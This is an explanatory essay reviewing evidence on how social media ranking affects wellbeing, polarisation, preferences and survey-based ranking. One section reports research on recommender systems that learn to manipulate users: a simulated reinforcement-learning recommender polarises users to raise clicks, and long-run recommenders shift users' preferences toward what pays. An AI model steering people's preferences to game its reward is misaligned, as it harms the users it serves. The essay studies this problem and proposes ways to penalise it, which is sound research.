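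The effects may also be larger than average in some groups. Allcott and colleagues found that the Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. Because they looked for these patterns after the fact, both need to be confirmed in a new trial. The Instagram finding would matter a great deal if confirmed, because much of the public argument about Instagram concerns young women.

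Meta began its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, in 2020, according to a November 2025 Reuters report on filings in a lawsuit by American school districts. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs accuse Meta of burying the result. Meta says it stopped the work because the method was flawed.

Meta's finding is consistent with the academic trials, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it. A single week off can feel like a holiday, and people who know they have given up an app may report the benefits they expect. The academic trials share the second problem, because participants know they have deactivated their accounts. In the ranking experiments, by contrast, most participants had little idea what the researchers had changed.

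In the Douyin trial, by contrast, people who stopped using the app for four weeks reported worse mental health than the control group, which surprised the researchers. Short videos may give people something that Facebook doesn't, or the difference may come from the country or the sample.

### How much use reflects habit and poor self-control

People in the 2018 trial felt better without Facebook, yet the typical user had wanted about $100 to give it up for four weeks. One explanation is that Facebook has benefits a mood survey misses, such as news and contact with distant friends. Another is that people use it partly out of habit or temptation, so their behavior overstates the app's value to them.

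Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried to measure this in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. It had two parts.

The researchers paid a randomly chosen group to use social media and a few other tempting apps less for three weeks. The group cut its use by almost an hour a day while the payments lasted, and in the three weeks after, it still used the apps about 20 minutes a day less than the control group. This is what one would expect from a habit that weakens with disuse. If use today had no effect on the desire to use the apps tomorrow, people should have gone back to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

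Another randomly assigned group got a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, with changes taking effect the next day. People used the tool without being paid to, and it cut their time on these apps by roughly a sixth. A person with perfect self-control would have no use for it, because she could stop whenever she wanted to.

The researchers then fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. For someone who spends 60 minutes a day on these apps, that would be about 19 minutes.

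The exact figure depends on the model, but the limits are good evidence that a problem exists. Sugden wanted to count the people who choose to restrain themselves instead of asking them whether they have a self-control problem, and this experiment came close to doing that. His objection that few people want such help looks weaker for phone use than for eating cake. However, the experiment did not measure the effect of ranking. Some of those 19 minutes may come from the order of the feed, and some from notifications, boredom or having a phone in one's pocket.

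### Leaving alone or leaving together

In all these trials, participants left the app while nearly everyone they knew stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) examined what would happen if participants and the people they knew left together.

Researchers first asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. They then asked how much students would need to be paid, or would be willing to pay, to have everyone at their college deactivate, themselves included. The researchers told students that some of these choices could be carried out, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

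On average, users wanted to be paid $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if they were the only ones leaving. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, off TikTok, and $10 to have everyone off Instagram.

These answers are consistent. If a student's current situation, in which everybody uses TikTok, counts as zero, being the only one without it is worth −$59 to her and a month in which nobody has it is worth +$28. The $87 difference is how much worse it is for her to be off TikTok when the others are still on it. She might miss their jokes and plans, or worry about what she is missing. Like the teenager whose friends make all their plans on one app, she is right to stay but would prefer that the app didn't exist.

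This undermines a common defence of the platforms, that people must benefit from an app if they would need a lot of money to give it up. The students would need the $59, but much of it would compensate them for being left out. The results may not apply to most adults, whose social lives overlap far less than students' do. None of the students had experienced a month without TikTok on campus either, and they might find it duller than they expected.

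A deactivation trial can underestimate what people would gain if everybody left the app. A participant gets the benefits of being off the app, such as more time, but she also has the disadvantage of being off it while others stay on it.

### When everyone's feed changes

The ranking experiments have a similar gap. Suppose that a new ranking affects a person's wellbeing in two ways, through her own feed and through what it does to everybody else:

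effect on her = b × (1 if her own feed changes, otherwise 0) + c × (share of other users whose feeds change)

In an experiment with a few thousand people on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, that share is close to zero for both the treatment and control groups, so the difference between the groups is b. If the platform gave everyone the new ranking, the share would be one and the effect would be b + c. If b were 0.01 SD and c were 0.04 SD, the experiment would estimate 0.01 SD, a fifth of the true effect of adopting the ranking. A sample ten times bigger would estimate b more precisely but still leave out c.

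c probably isn't zero. People consider what gets attention when they write posts, so a ranking that stopped rewarding insults would probably lead to fewer insults. Milli and colleagues raise this as a limit of the chronological feed experiment, since the people whose posts filled those feeds were still writing for the normal algorithm. Stray and colleagues add that less polarised people share polarising material less often, so their friends would see less of it too.

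Both groups expect these effects to add to the benefits of a better ranking, or to the harms of a bad one. That seems likely, but the effects could also work in the opposite direction. Once a ranking rewards compassion and personal stories, people who want attention will learn to fake them, much as some X users learned to fish for replies.

### How much a null result rules out

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the estimated effect on wellbeing was −0.003 SD (standard error 0.019, 95 percent confidence interval about −0.040 to +0.034). This is strong evidence against a large average effect. But giving up Facebook entirely improved mood by only 0.060 SD, on a different questionnaire. If a better ranking had half that effect, or 0.03 SD, an experiment this precise would detect it only about one time in three.

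The participants also had little exposure to the changed feeds. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, where they spent an average of eight or nine minutes a day on the three platforms. More than half of them said they used social media for over 90 minutes a day in total, mostly where the extension couldn't change their feeds. Piccardi and colleagues asked people to use X only in the browser, and those people had the feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day. This may be one reason why a week of their ranking changed feelings about the other party about as much as months of the other five rankings did.

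An average near zero can also hide harm to a minority. If a ranking made 5 percent of users worse off by half a standard deviation, which is a serious harm, and did nothing to the rest, the average would fall by 0.025 SD, well inside the interval. Subgroup results can help, but they need larger samples, and the most vulnerable people may not join a study or may drop out. Of the 9,386 participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that the rankers caused people to drop out, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but the people who stayed may not be typical.

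Re-ranking experiments also have a limit that larger samples can't fix, because they compare one feed with another. A difference of zero would be as consistent with both feeds being harmful as with both being harmless. If the harm comes from scrolling at midnight instead of sleeping, a better order of posts might not reduce it. The lack of a lasting benefit in the re-ranking trials is therefore compatible with the small benefit found in most trials of leaving the app.

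Timing is another limit. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the 2020 project, said that three months with a different feed might have been too short a time to change political attitudes, or might have come too late, after years of use. The same could be true of wellbeing. Someone who has used Facebook for ten years has friendships, habits and opinions that the feed helped to form, and six months of better posts won't undo them.

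None of this evidence shows that ranking makes people miserable. A large effect of engagement ranking on the average adult's wellbeing is hard to reconcile with the finding that changing the ranking for six months had no measurable effect, and the small dose only partly explains that result. The evidence fits better with a small average effect, a larger effect on a few people, or an effect that would appear only if everyone's feed changed.

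## How ranking changes users and what is posted

Suppose an app shows a new user a chess clip and she watches it to the end. The app shows her more chess, she learns the openings and the players' names, and within a month she watches mostly chess. The app's model now correctly predicts that she will watch chess, but its data can't show whether she would have become a fan without the recommendations.

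The ranking affects what people do, and the company trains the next version on what they did. Position bias distorts the record of people's tastes, but this loop can also change the tastes themselves. It can also change what people post, because they see which posts get attention.

### Two ways to predict clicks better

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender's click predictions can become more accurate either because the recommender improves or because its users become easier to predict. Users can become easier to predict because their interests change or because the less predictable ones leave.

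In *Human Compatible* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Russell wrote that the way to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage, calls the claim "pretty bold and surprising" and asks what supports it.

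Russell claims that feeds change what people want, and that a system does this because it is rewarded for the result. Evidence for the first claim isn't necessarily evidence for the second.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested the second part in a simulation. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase its total reward over time, and companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on using it for recommendations. The simulated system recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. The researchers also programmed partisan users to become more likely to click on their own side's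 posts after seeing posts from the opposing side.

Recommending only left-wing posts would get an expected 12 clicks from this user over 30 posts (30 × 0.4). Suppose that eight right-wing posts would raise her chance of clicking left-wing ones to 70 percent, an invented figure. Showing those eight first would get an expected 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.7 = 16.2 clicks. Over only ten posts, the same tactic would get 2.2 clicks instead of 4. With these numbers, polarising the user increases total clicks only if the reward counts clicks over more than 16 posts.

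The trained system did much the same. It first tried centrist and left-wing posts on left-wing users to find out who they were, then showed them mostly right-wing posts, and switched to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try this on centrists, because the rule didn't apply to them. A simpler system, which recommended posts at random for the first ten and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned similar rewards. A company might therefore lose little by avoiding the polarising strategy, but training repeatedly produced that strategy.

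The researchers built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the simulation shows only that a system can find and exploit such an effect if it exists. It does not test whether real people react to opposing views this way.

Rewarding a recommender only for the next click gives it no incentive to change users, but Krueger and colleagues found that the procedure for selecting between recommenders can restore that incentive. They trained several recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In a toy news environment, this made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Companies' A/B tests resemble this procedure. A version that happens to make people more predictable over several weeks may win the test, even though no engineer intended that effect.

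Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the recommenders between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in their simplest tests but worked poorly in the news environment.

### Estimating and penalising a shift

An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by what a recommender shows her. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating such shifts before a company releases a new system, and training the system to avoid the suspicious ones.

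The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, because nobody can observe real preferences directly. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, like a compass bearing. Each item also has a direction, and users value items more the closer they are to their own direction. Over time, users drift toward preferences that the feed seems likely to satisfy. The researchers made users in some parts of the circle choose more consistently, which gives a system with a long-run reward an incentive to move users there.

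The method has three steps:

1. A neural network learns from past records of what the system offered and what users chose. It infers each user's preferences and how they change, given an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. It can then simulate users' reactions to a recommender that nobody has released, one choice at a time.
2. The designers pick "safe shifts", which are paths they trust not to be particularly harmful. Carroll and colleagues use two. In one, the user keeps her initial preferences. In the other, her preferences change as they would if the recommender showed her random items, which stands in for natural change.
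3. The designers ask how much the user would have valued the items she chose if her preferences had followed each safe path. They add these two scores to ordinary engagement and train the recommender to maximise the total.

The table gives average scores for three recommenders. "Short-sighted" means trained for immediate engagement, and "long-run" means trained by reinforcement learning for engagement over the whole ten-step interaction.

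| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Her preferences after natural change | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run system's recommendations scored highest when judged by the preferences users had developed while using it, but were worth about nothing when judged by the preferences users started with. The short-sighted system also shifted users' preferences, though less, so removing the long-run reward doesn't remove the problem.

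The penalty brought recommendations much closer to what users had originally wanted, but it reduced the long-run system's engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slightly lower engagement, though a company that depends on advertising would probably consider it a large loss. When they used the learned model of users instead of the true one, they still ranked the systems correctly. However, the learned model gave an unpenalised system a total score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36, so it understated the problem.

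Random recommendations are also a doubtful standard for natural change, because they depend on what is in the catalogue. If 60 percent of an app's videos are celebrity gossip, users who are shown random videos will see mostly gossip, and the resulting changes in them will count as natural. Carroll and colleagues accept that their safe paths are incomplete and will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

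### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The strongest field evidence that a ranking changes political views comes from Gauthier and colleagues, who found effects on some opinions but none on affective polarization. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Because 76 percent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one, they could test the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off separately.

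Turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved an index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25 percent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33 to 41 percent. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions.

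Part of the explanation seems to be that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8 percent of the others. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed would also have been 9 percentage points higher for those who had turned the algorithm on. Switching back to chronological order would not have restored their old feed.

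Three months of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram changed no political attitudes, perhaps partly because the users had already built their networks with the algorithm on.

The evidence about followed accounts is weaker than the evidence about opinions. It comes from two groups of about 280 people each, so the 3.7-point gap is about ten people. People who had picked the chronological feed may also differ from those who kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but a wish for more control, for example, could still contribute to it. The change in opinions appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

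X's algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1 percent against 14.6 percent) and far fewer posts from news organisations (11.3 percent against 26.7 percent). Reading different posts may change people's opinions even if no part of the system gains from the change. The experiment therefore supports the first part of Russell's claim, that ranking changes users, but leaves open whether X's system moved people to the right because conservatives are easier to predict.

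### The sleep campaign

A platform can also change its own recommender by accident. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a wellbeing campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps in the spring of 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking score of these videos for a random tenth of its users, until each user had received one.

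Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the campaign group used the app 14.75 percent more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 percent more overall. Eight weeks later, after the boost had ended, their late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher. Only 18 percent of the campaign group had received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the others, so the effect on those who saw one must have been much larger than the group average.

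The researchers think the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The reminder gave those people a celebrity to watch, and the recommender learned from their response. After the campaign, their feeds contained more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about news and books. The categories that gained most tended to be ones that fans of celebrity videos already saw often. Use of live broadcasts, which this recommender doesn't rank, stayed the same.

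Random assignment shows that the campaign increased viewing, but the reason is less certain. Celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03 to about 2.06 percent of recommendations, which seems too small a change to keep people up. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system also got better at picking videos within each category, since people watched a larger share of what it recommended in almost every category. They can't fully rule out that friendly messages from celebrities simply made people like the app more.

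They also didn't measure sleep or satisfaction, so people may have welcomed some of the extra viewing, but the campaign was meant to reduce viewing. The reminder appeared to meet Thaler's three conditions for a good nudge, but people's reactions to it became training data.

### A list that changes while its readers stay the same

The loop can also change what people read without changing their tastes. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) showed people lists of ten articles about one event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right. Each participant clicked on one article and said whether they would like or share it.

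In a first experiment, 432 Americans saw lists of articles in random order. Each step up the list made a click about 9 percent more likely, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to get a click as the tenth (1.09⁹ ≈ 2.2). People favoured articles that matched their own politics. Those at the political extremes said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30 to 40 percent for everyone else.

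In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed in response to earlier readers' choices. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same order. The other kept separate lists for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers, and gave an article one point for a click alone and 101 points for a click followed by a like or share. Under the second version, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20 percent more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. Far-right articles averaged position 7.7 in the shared list and 3.2 in the list for right-wing readers.

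Each person saw only one list per topic, so the lists had no time to change anyone's preferences. The most partisan readers gave out most of the points, which moved extreme articles to positions where moderate readers were more likely to click them. A company watching the clicks could easily conclude that its moderate users had become more extreme.

The size of the effect depends on the design. A weight of 101 to 1 is much larger than the weights X has published, and the experiment changed personalisation and the reward for sharing at the same time. D'Ignazi and colleagues separated the two only in simulations, where each increased extreme reading. In the experiment, they ran only three lists for each topic under each version, but the direction of the results matched their simulations well.

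### What creators learn

People who post for a living, or to win votes, have a strong reason to learn which posts a ranking promotes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of American politicians who became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on persuasion misses this effect. Even if a ranking changed no reader's beliefs, it could still change what is available to read, because posters learn which posts spread.

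His article is a commentary with no new data, but the ranking experiments do miss this effect because they change too few feeds for posters to notice.

Creators can also stop posting. Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) argue in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that matching each user to the item she likes best can make users worse off in the long run, because it ignores what creators need.

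Suppose a chess teacher needs 1,000 viewers a week to keep making videos. For 900 people, her videos are worth 10 a week and a comedian's, their next-best option, are worth 4. Another 100 people value the comedian's videos at 10 and hers at 9. If the app shows everyone their favourite, she has 900 viewers and quits, and the total value falls from 10,000 to 4,600 a week. If the app sends her the other 100 people too, she stays and the total is 9,900.

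Those 100 people get a slightly worse feed so that 900 others can keep a much better one. This may be good overall, but the people being steered are worse off.

### The YouTube rabbit hole

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested the best-known claim about feeds changing people, that YouTube's recommendations led viewers from ordinary videos to increasingly extreme ones. They tracked what 1,181 Americans watched in 2020 and found that a small group, who already scored high on racial and gender resentment, did most of the viewing of extremist and similar channels. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, meaning feeds that narrow until people see mostly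 what they agree with.

This is good evidence that YouTube wasn't leading many ordinary viewers to extremist channels in 2020, but weaker evidence about earlier years, because YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce such videos. Also, someone who found a channel through YouTube's suggestions in 2017 and subscribed would count in 2020 as having come by choice. The X experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happened on YouTube. The viewers' existing resentment suggests that many would have looked for these channels anyway.

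### Which self should judge?

A woman who switches on X's algorithm in July might by September follow several conservative activists and be glad she found them, though in July she would have called them cranks. Thaler and Sunstein's standard, whether people are better off "as judged by themselves", gives different answers depending on whether it uses her views from July or September.

In September she knows more, because she has read the accounts. If only her July verdict counted, a feed could never benefit people by introducing them to something they expected to dislike, and someone who came to love opera that way would count as harmed. But the feed helped produce her September verdict, so if only that verdict counted, a company could pass the test by changing people until they approved. Carroll and colleagues' long-run recommender did something similar to its simulated users.

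Carroll and colleagues hedge by giving equal weight to the earlier self, the later self and the self who would have emerged under random recommendations. They use the third as a practical substitute for an ideal user who can see and take in everything available and fully controls how her preferences develop. This ideal user resembles the inner rational agent whose existence Sugden doubts, and a random feed is a poor guide to what such a user would want.

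It may be more useful to judge how a user's preferences changed. Krueger and colleagues don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds. Kasirzadeh and Evans define tampering by comparing a system with one trained in a world where recommendations can't affect preferences. If the two would recommend different things, the real system is exploiting its influence on the user. The user can object to that even if she likes her new tastes.

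That comparison doesn't settle the case of the woman on X, whose views may have changed only as a side effect of ranking by engagement. She seems better able to judge whether to accept that kind of influence before she uses the feed, because it has not yet shaped her answer, but she is better able to judge particular accounts afterward, because she has read them. This division works only for someone who had settled views before she started using feeds, which excludes a person who has used them since she was twelve.

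## Ranking by what users say about posts

A platform can collect users' judgements of whether a video was worth watching through a survey question under the video, a star rating or a "not interested" button, and use them alongside clicks and viewing time to rank posts. The feed that researchers simulated from Twitter users' ratings contained less anger than Twitter's own, but those users had rated every candidate post, and hardly any users rate posts on a real platform.

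### Filling in the missing answers

Li, He and colleagues (2026), engineers at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that their system shows a questionnaire on about 0.5 percent of video views and that users answer fewer than 2 percent of these questionnaires. That makes at most about one answer per 10,000 views, or one every 50 days from someone who watches 200 videos a day. Asking more often would interrupt people more.

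Platforms therefore predict the answers they don't have. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Show a short question to a random sample of viewers just after a video.
2. Adjust the results for the kinds of people who tend to answer.
3. Train a model to predict the answer from information the platform has about every user and video, such as its existing predictions of likes and viewing time.
4. Run the model on every candidate video, multiply the predicted answer by a weight, and add the result to the video's score.

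Suppose video A is a clip that keeps promising a surprise, and video B is a cooking lesson. On engagement alone, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.50. The survey question is "Was this worth your time?", and the model predicts a 40 percent chance that this user would say yes for A and a 60 percent chance for B. If the survey term has a weight of 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 and B scores 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10, so B ranks first. With a weight of 0.25, A ranks first, 0.70 to 0.65. They tie at a weight of 0.5.

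Models predict survey answers only roughly. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, one platform reported that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they explain about 4 percent of the variation. Models probably predict clicks better, because a platform records thousands of views for every survey answer, but the workshop produced no figure for clicks.

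A weak model also has less influence on the ranking. If half of all answers are "yes" and the correlation is 0.2, well-calibrated predictions will mostly fall between 40 and 60 percent, so the survey term needs a large weight to change the order. A weak model can still help when there are many candidates. If the platform picked the 1 percent of videos with the highest predictions, their real ratings would average about half a standard deviation above the mean, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

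Li and colleagues address a related problem, which is that behaviour data outweigh the few questionnaire answers when one model learns from both. They train a small separate part of the network on the answers, then use it to shift the main ranking toward videos that people called satisfying. They report higher satisfaction in live tests, and the company now uses the system.

### What Meta, YouTube and Pinterest report

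Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which viewers rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. Meta's earlier rules for guessing people's interests were right for 48.3 percent of the videos they labelled a match, while the new model is right for 63.2 percent. The new model also finds 66.1 percent of the real matches, up from 45.4 percent.

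In Meta's test with over 10 million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4 percent and cut low ratings by 6.84 percent. Total engagement also rose, by 5.2 percent. The better ratings show that the model works as intended, but they are answers to the same kind of question whose answers it learned to predict. A separate measure, such as whether people later regretted their time on the app, would be stronger evidence that users were better off.

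YouTube has used surveys for years. In a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, it said that it asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. It predicts ratings for everyone who wasn't asked and checks the predictions against some survey answers it keeps out of the training data. Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery at YouTube, explained why YouTube uses surveys in a September 2026 interview quoted in OutlierKit's *YouTube Satisfaction Signals* (2026). A viewer may have watched a video for a long time "hoping for a payoff", he said, "and it just didn't deliver".

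Surveys are only one of many signals YouTube uses, though. Its help page, *How YouTube recommendations work*, also lists likes, searches and subscriptions, and YouTube says there that its homepage relies primarily on watch history.

Pinterest has tried to get similar information without asking users. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model that favours Pins (images and links) that people save and later come back to. The topics with the most lasting interest included event planning, health and home decor. Coming back to a saved recipe is still behaviour rather than a stated opinion, but it takes more thought than pausing on a video.

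### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Some buttons express a clear judgement even though few people press them. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used Twitter's "See less often" button to estimate how much each common behaviour indicates that a user valued what she saw. They call the button an anchor, meaning a signal they trust. Their data covered three days of recommended notifications, such as "Users A, B, C just liked User Z's tweet", and came from millions of users.

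The method treats value, V, as a fact that nobody can observe directly. V is 1 if the user valued the notification and 0 if she didn't. The aim is to find P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that she valued it given everything she did. For Twitter, the main assumptions are:

- Nobody presses "See less often" on a notification she values.
- Pressing the button comes last, so it doesn't cause the other behaviours.
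- Among people who don't value a notification, the chance of pressing depends only on how they reached it, for example whether they opened it, and not on what they did next.

It follows that, among people who reached a notification in the same way:

P(V = 0 | behaviour) = P(press | behaviour) ÷ P(press | V = 0)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 percent of people who open a notification they don't value press the button, while 0.2 percent of all people who open a notification and reply press it. Then 0.2 ÷ 2 = 10 percent of the people who replied didn't value the notification, so the probability that someone who replied valued it is 0.9. If 0.5 percent of those who watch an attached video press the button, the probability that someone who watched valued the notification is 0.75.

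The researchers had to estimate the 2 percent, because nobody can see who didn't value a notification. Twitter had sent some notifications at random, and the researchers assumed that users valued none of these, so they could use them to estimate how often people open notifications they don't value. They also assumed that users valued half of all notifications in the main data, and combined these figures with the number of presses. Both assumptions are crude, and users must have valued some of the random notifications. The assumption of one half matters less, because it mainly rescales the results.

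The table gives some of the estimates.

| Behaviour | Probability that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Turned off notifications | 0 |
| Clicked it in the app's notifications tab | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | 0.77 |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 6 seconds | 0.80 |
| Clicked a link in the tweet | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.93 |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 0.95 |

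Retweets were stronger evidence of value than replies, whereas Twitter's 2023 formula gave replies far more points. The method can also account for combinations that a weighted sum would miss. For example, a long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had opened the app through the notification (0.91), but not if she was already in the app when she clicked it (0.64).

The results depend heavily on which behaviours the model links together. An earlier version left out the fact that people usually open a notification before they press "See less often", and it gave a click a value of only 0.32, as if opening a notification were a sign of disliking it. The researchers added the missing link and got a more sensible order. They then judged the model mainly by whether its order was sensible, which is weak evidence because they had already revised the model on that basis. They suggest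 comparing its estimates with survey answers but didn't do so.

The third assumption is doubtful for the material that critics of engagement worry about most. A person who can't stop staring at a nasty argument may be less likely to press the button than someone who is bored, even if neither values it. The method would count her not pressing as a sign of value. This could partly explain why a 12-second stay scores higher than a reply.

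### Effects on engagement and retention

By 2024, five of the seven platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues were using surveys about individual posts in addition to engagement predictions. Engagement predictions work well for keeping people on a platform. For example, users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users.

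Many participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to score worse on quality, especially in politics and health. Giving weight to quality therefore usually reduces engagement at first, though it had benefits later in the Facebook and YouTube tests.

The evidence that surveys increase retention was less settled. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but other surveys didn't, and the result depended on the survey's wording and the company's definition of retention. The workshop paper's abstract states that surveys can increase retention, but its main text says there was no clear public evidence of this. There was better evidence that surveys change what people see. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation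 by 12 percent.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Meta researchers Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. A model predicts the probability of a positive answer. Videos above 0.76 get a fixed bonus, and videos below 0.38 get a penalty that grows as the prediction falls. Videos in between keep their original score, so the least certain predictions don't affect the order.

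Over 14 days, this raised sessions per user by 0.030 percent, about one extra visit per 3,300, with a margin of error almost as large as the effect. It also cut "not interested" feedback by 2.6 percent and reported content by 1.36 percent. The test suggests that a company can use survey answers without losing visits, but two weeks is too short to show an effect on long-term retention.

### Who answers, and what the question does to the answer

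People who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them. Suppose a platform shows 10,000 surveys to heavy users and 10,000 to light users. 400 heavy users answer, and 80 percent of them are satisfied. Only 100 light users answer, and 50 percent of them are satisfied. Satisfaction in the raw results is 74 percent (370 out of 500), but it would be 65 percent if both groups had answered equally often.

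Companies correct for this by giving more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. In the example, each light user's answer would count four times as much as a heavy user's. Bakhshi and colleagues calculate such weights from age, region, past activity and time on the platform. The correction fails if satisfaction affects who answers within a group, for instance if annoyed light users are more likely than contented ones to ignore surveys.

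The rules for showing a survey can also exclude people. Kuaishou surveys only viewers who have watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses those who skipped at once. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their surveys whether the person had watched or skipped.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Several workshop participants had found that asking "Does this post make you angry?" gets very different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Others said that five-point scales produce mostly fours and fives, since "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. A ranking system can't learn much from a question if nearly every video gets a high rating. This explains why a YouTube survey offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

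### Do the feedback buttons work?

A "not interested" button is always available, unlike a survey, but few people use it. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform increased participation up to tenfold with techniques such as making controls easier to find.

Even rare feedback can improve the ranking for everybody. In 2022, Facebook trained a model to predict who would dismiss a post. Using it in the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 percent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent. But people who dismiss a post usually want their own feeds to change, and audits have reached different conclusions about whether dismissing posts does that.

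Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports an experiment with 22,722 volunteers on YouTube. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. For some people the button secretly did nothing, and for others it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations resembled the videos people had rejected. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 percent, "Dislike" prevented 12 percent, and "Not interested" prevented 11 percent.

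Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found almost the opposite. Their automated accounts each watched 40 videos on a political or anti-religious topic, then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of such videos from the homepage on average. No method clearly reduced how many of them were recommended beside a video that was playing.

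The difference in method probably explains much of the gap. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly when the topic came up, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed it much less often. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that 6,147 people rejected 30,314 videos in nearly seven months, or about five each, and kept using YouTube normally in between. The button therefore seems to work for very persistent users, but most people would reasonably expect a few presses to be enough. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44 percent were unaware of the "Not interested" button.

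Both sets of YouTube data are from 2022 or earlier, and audits go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated an audit after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly.

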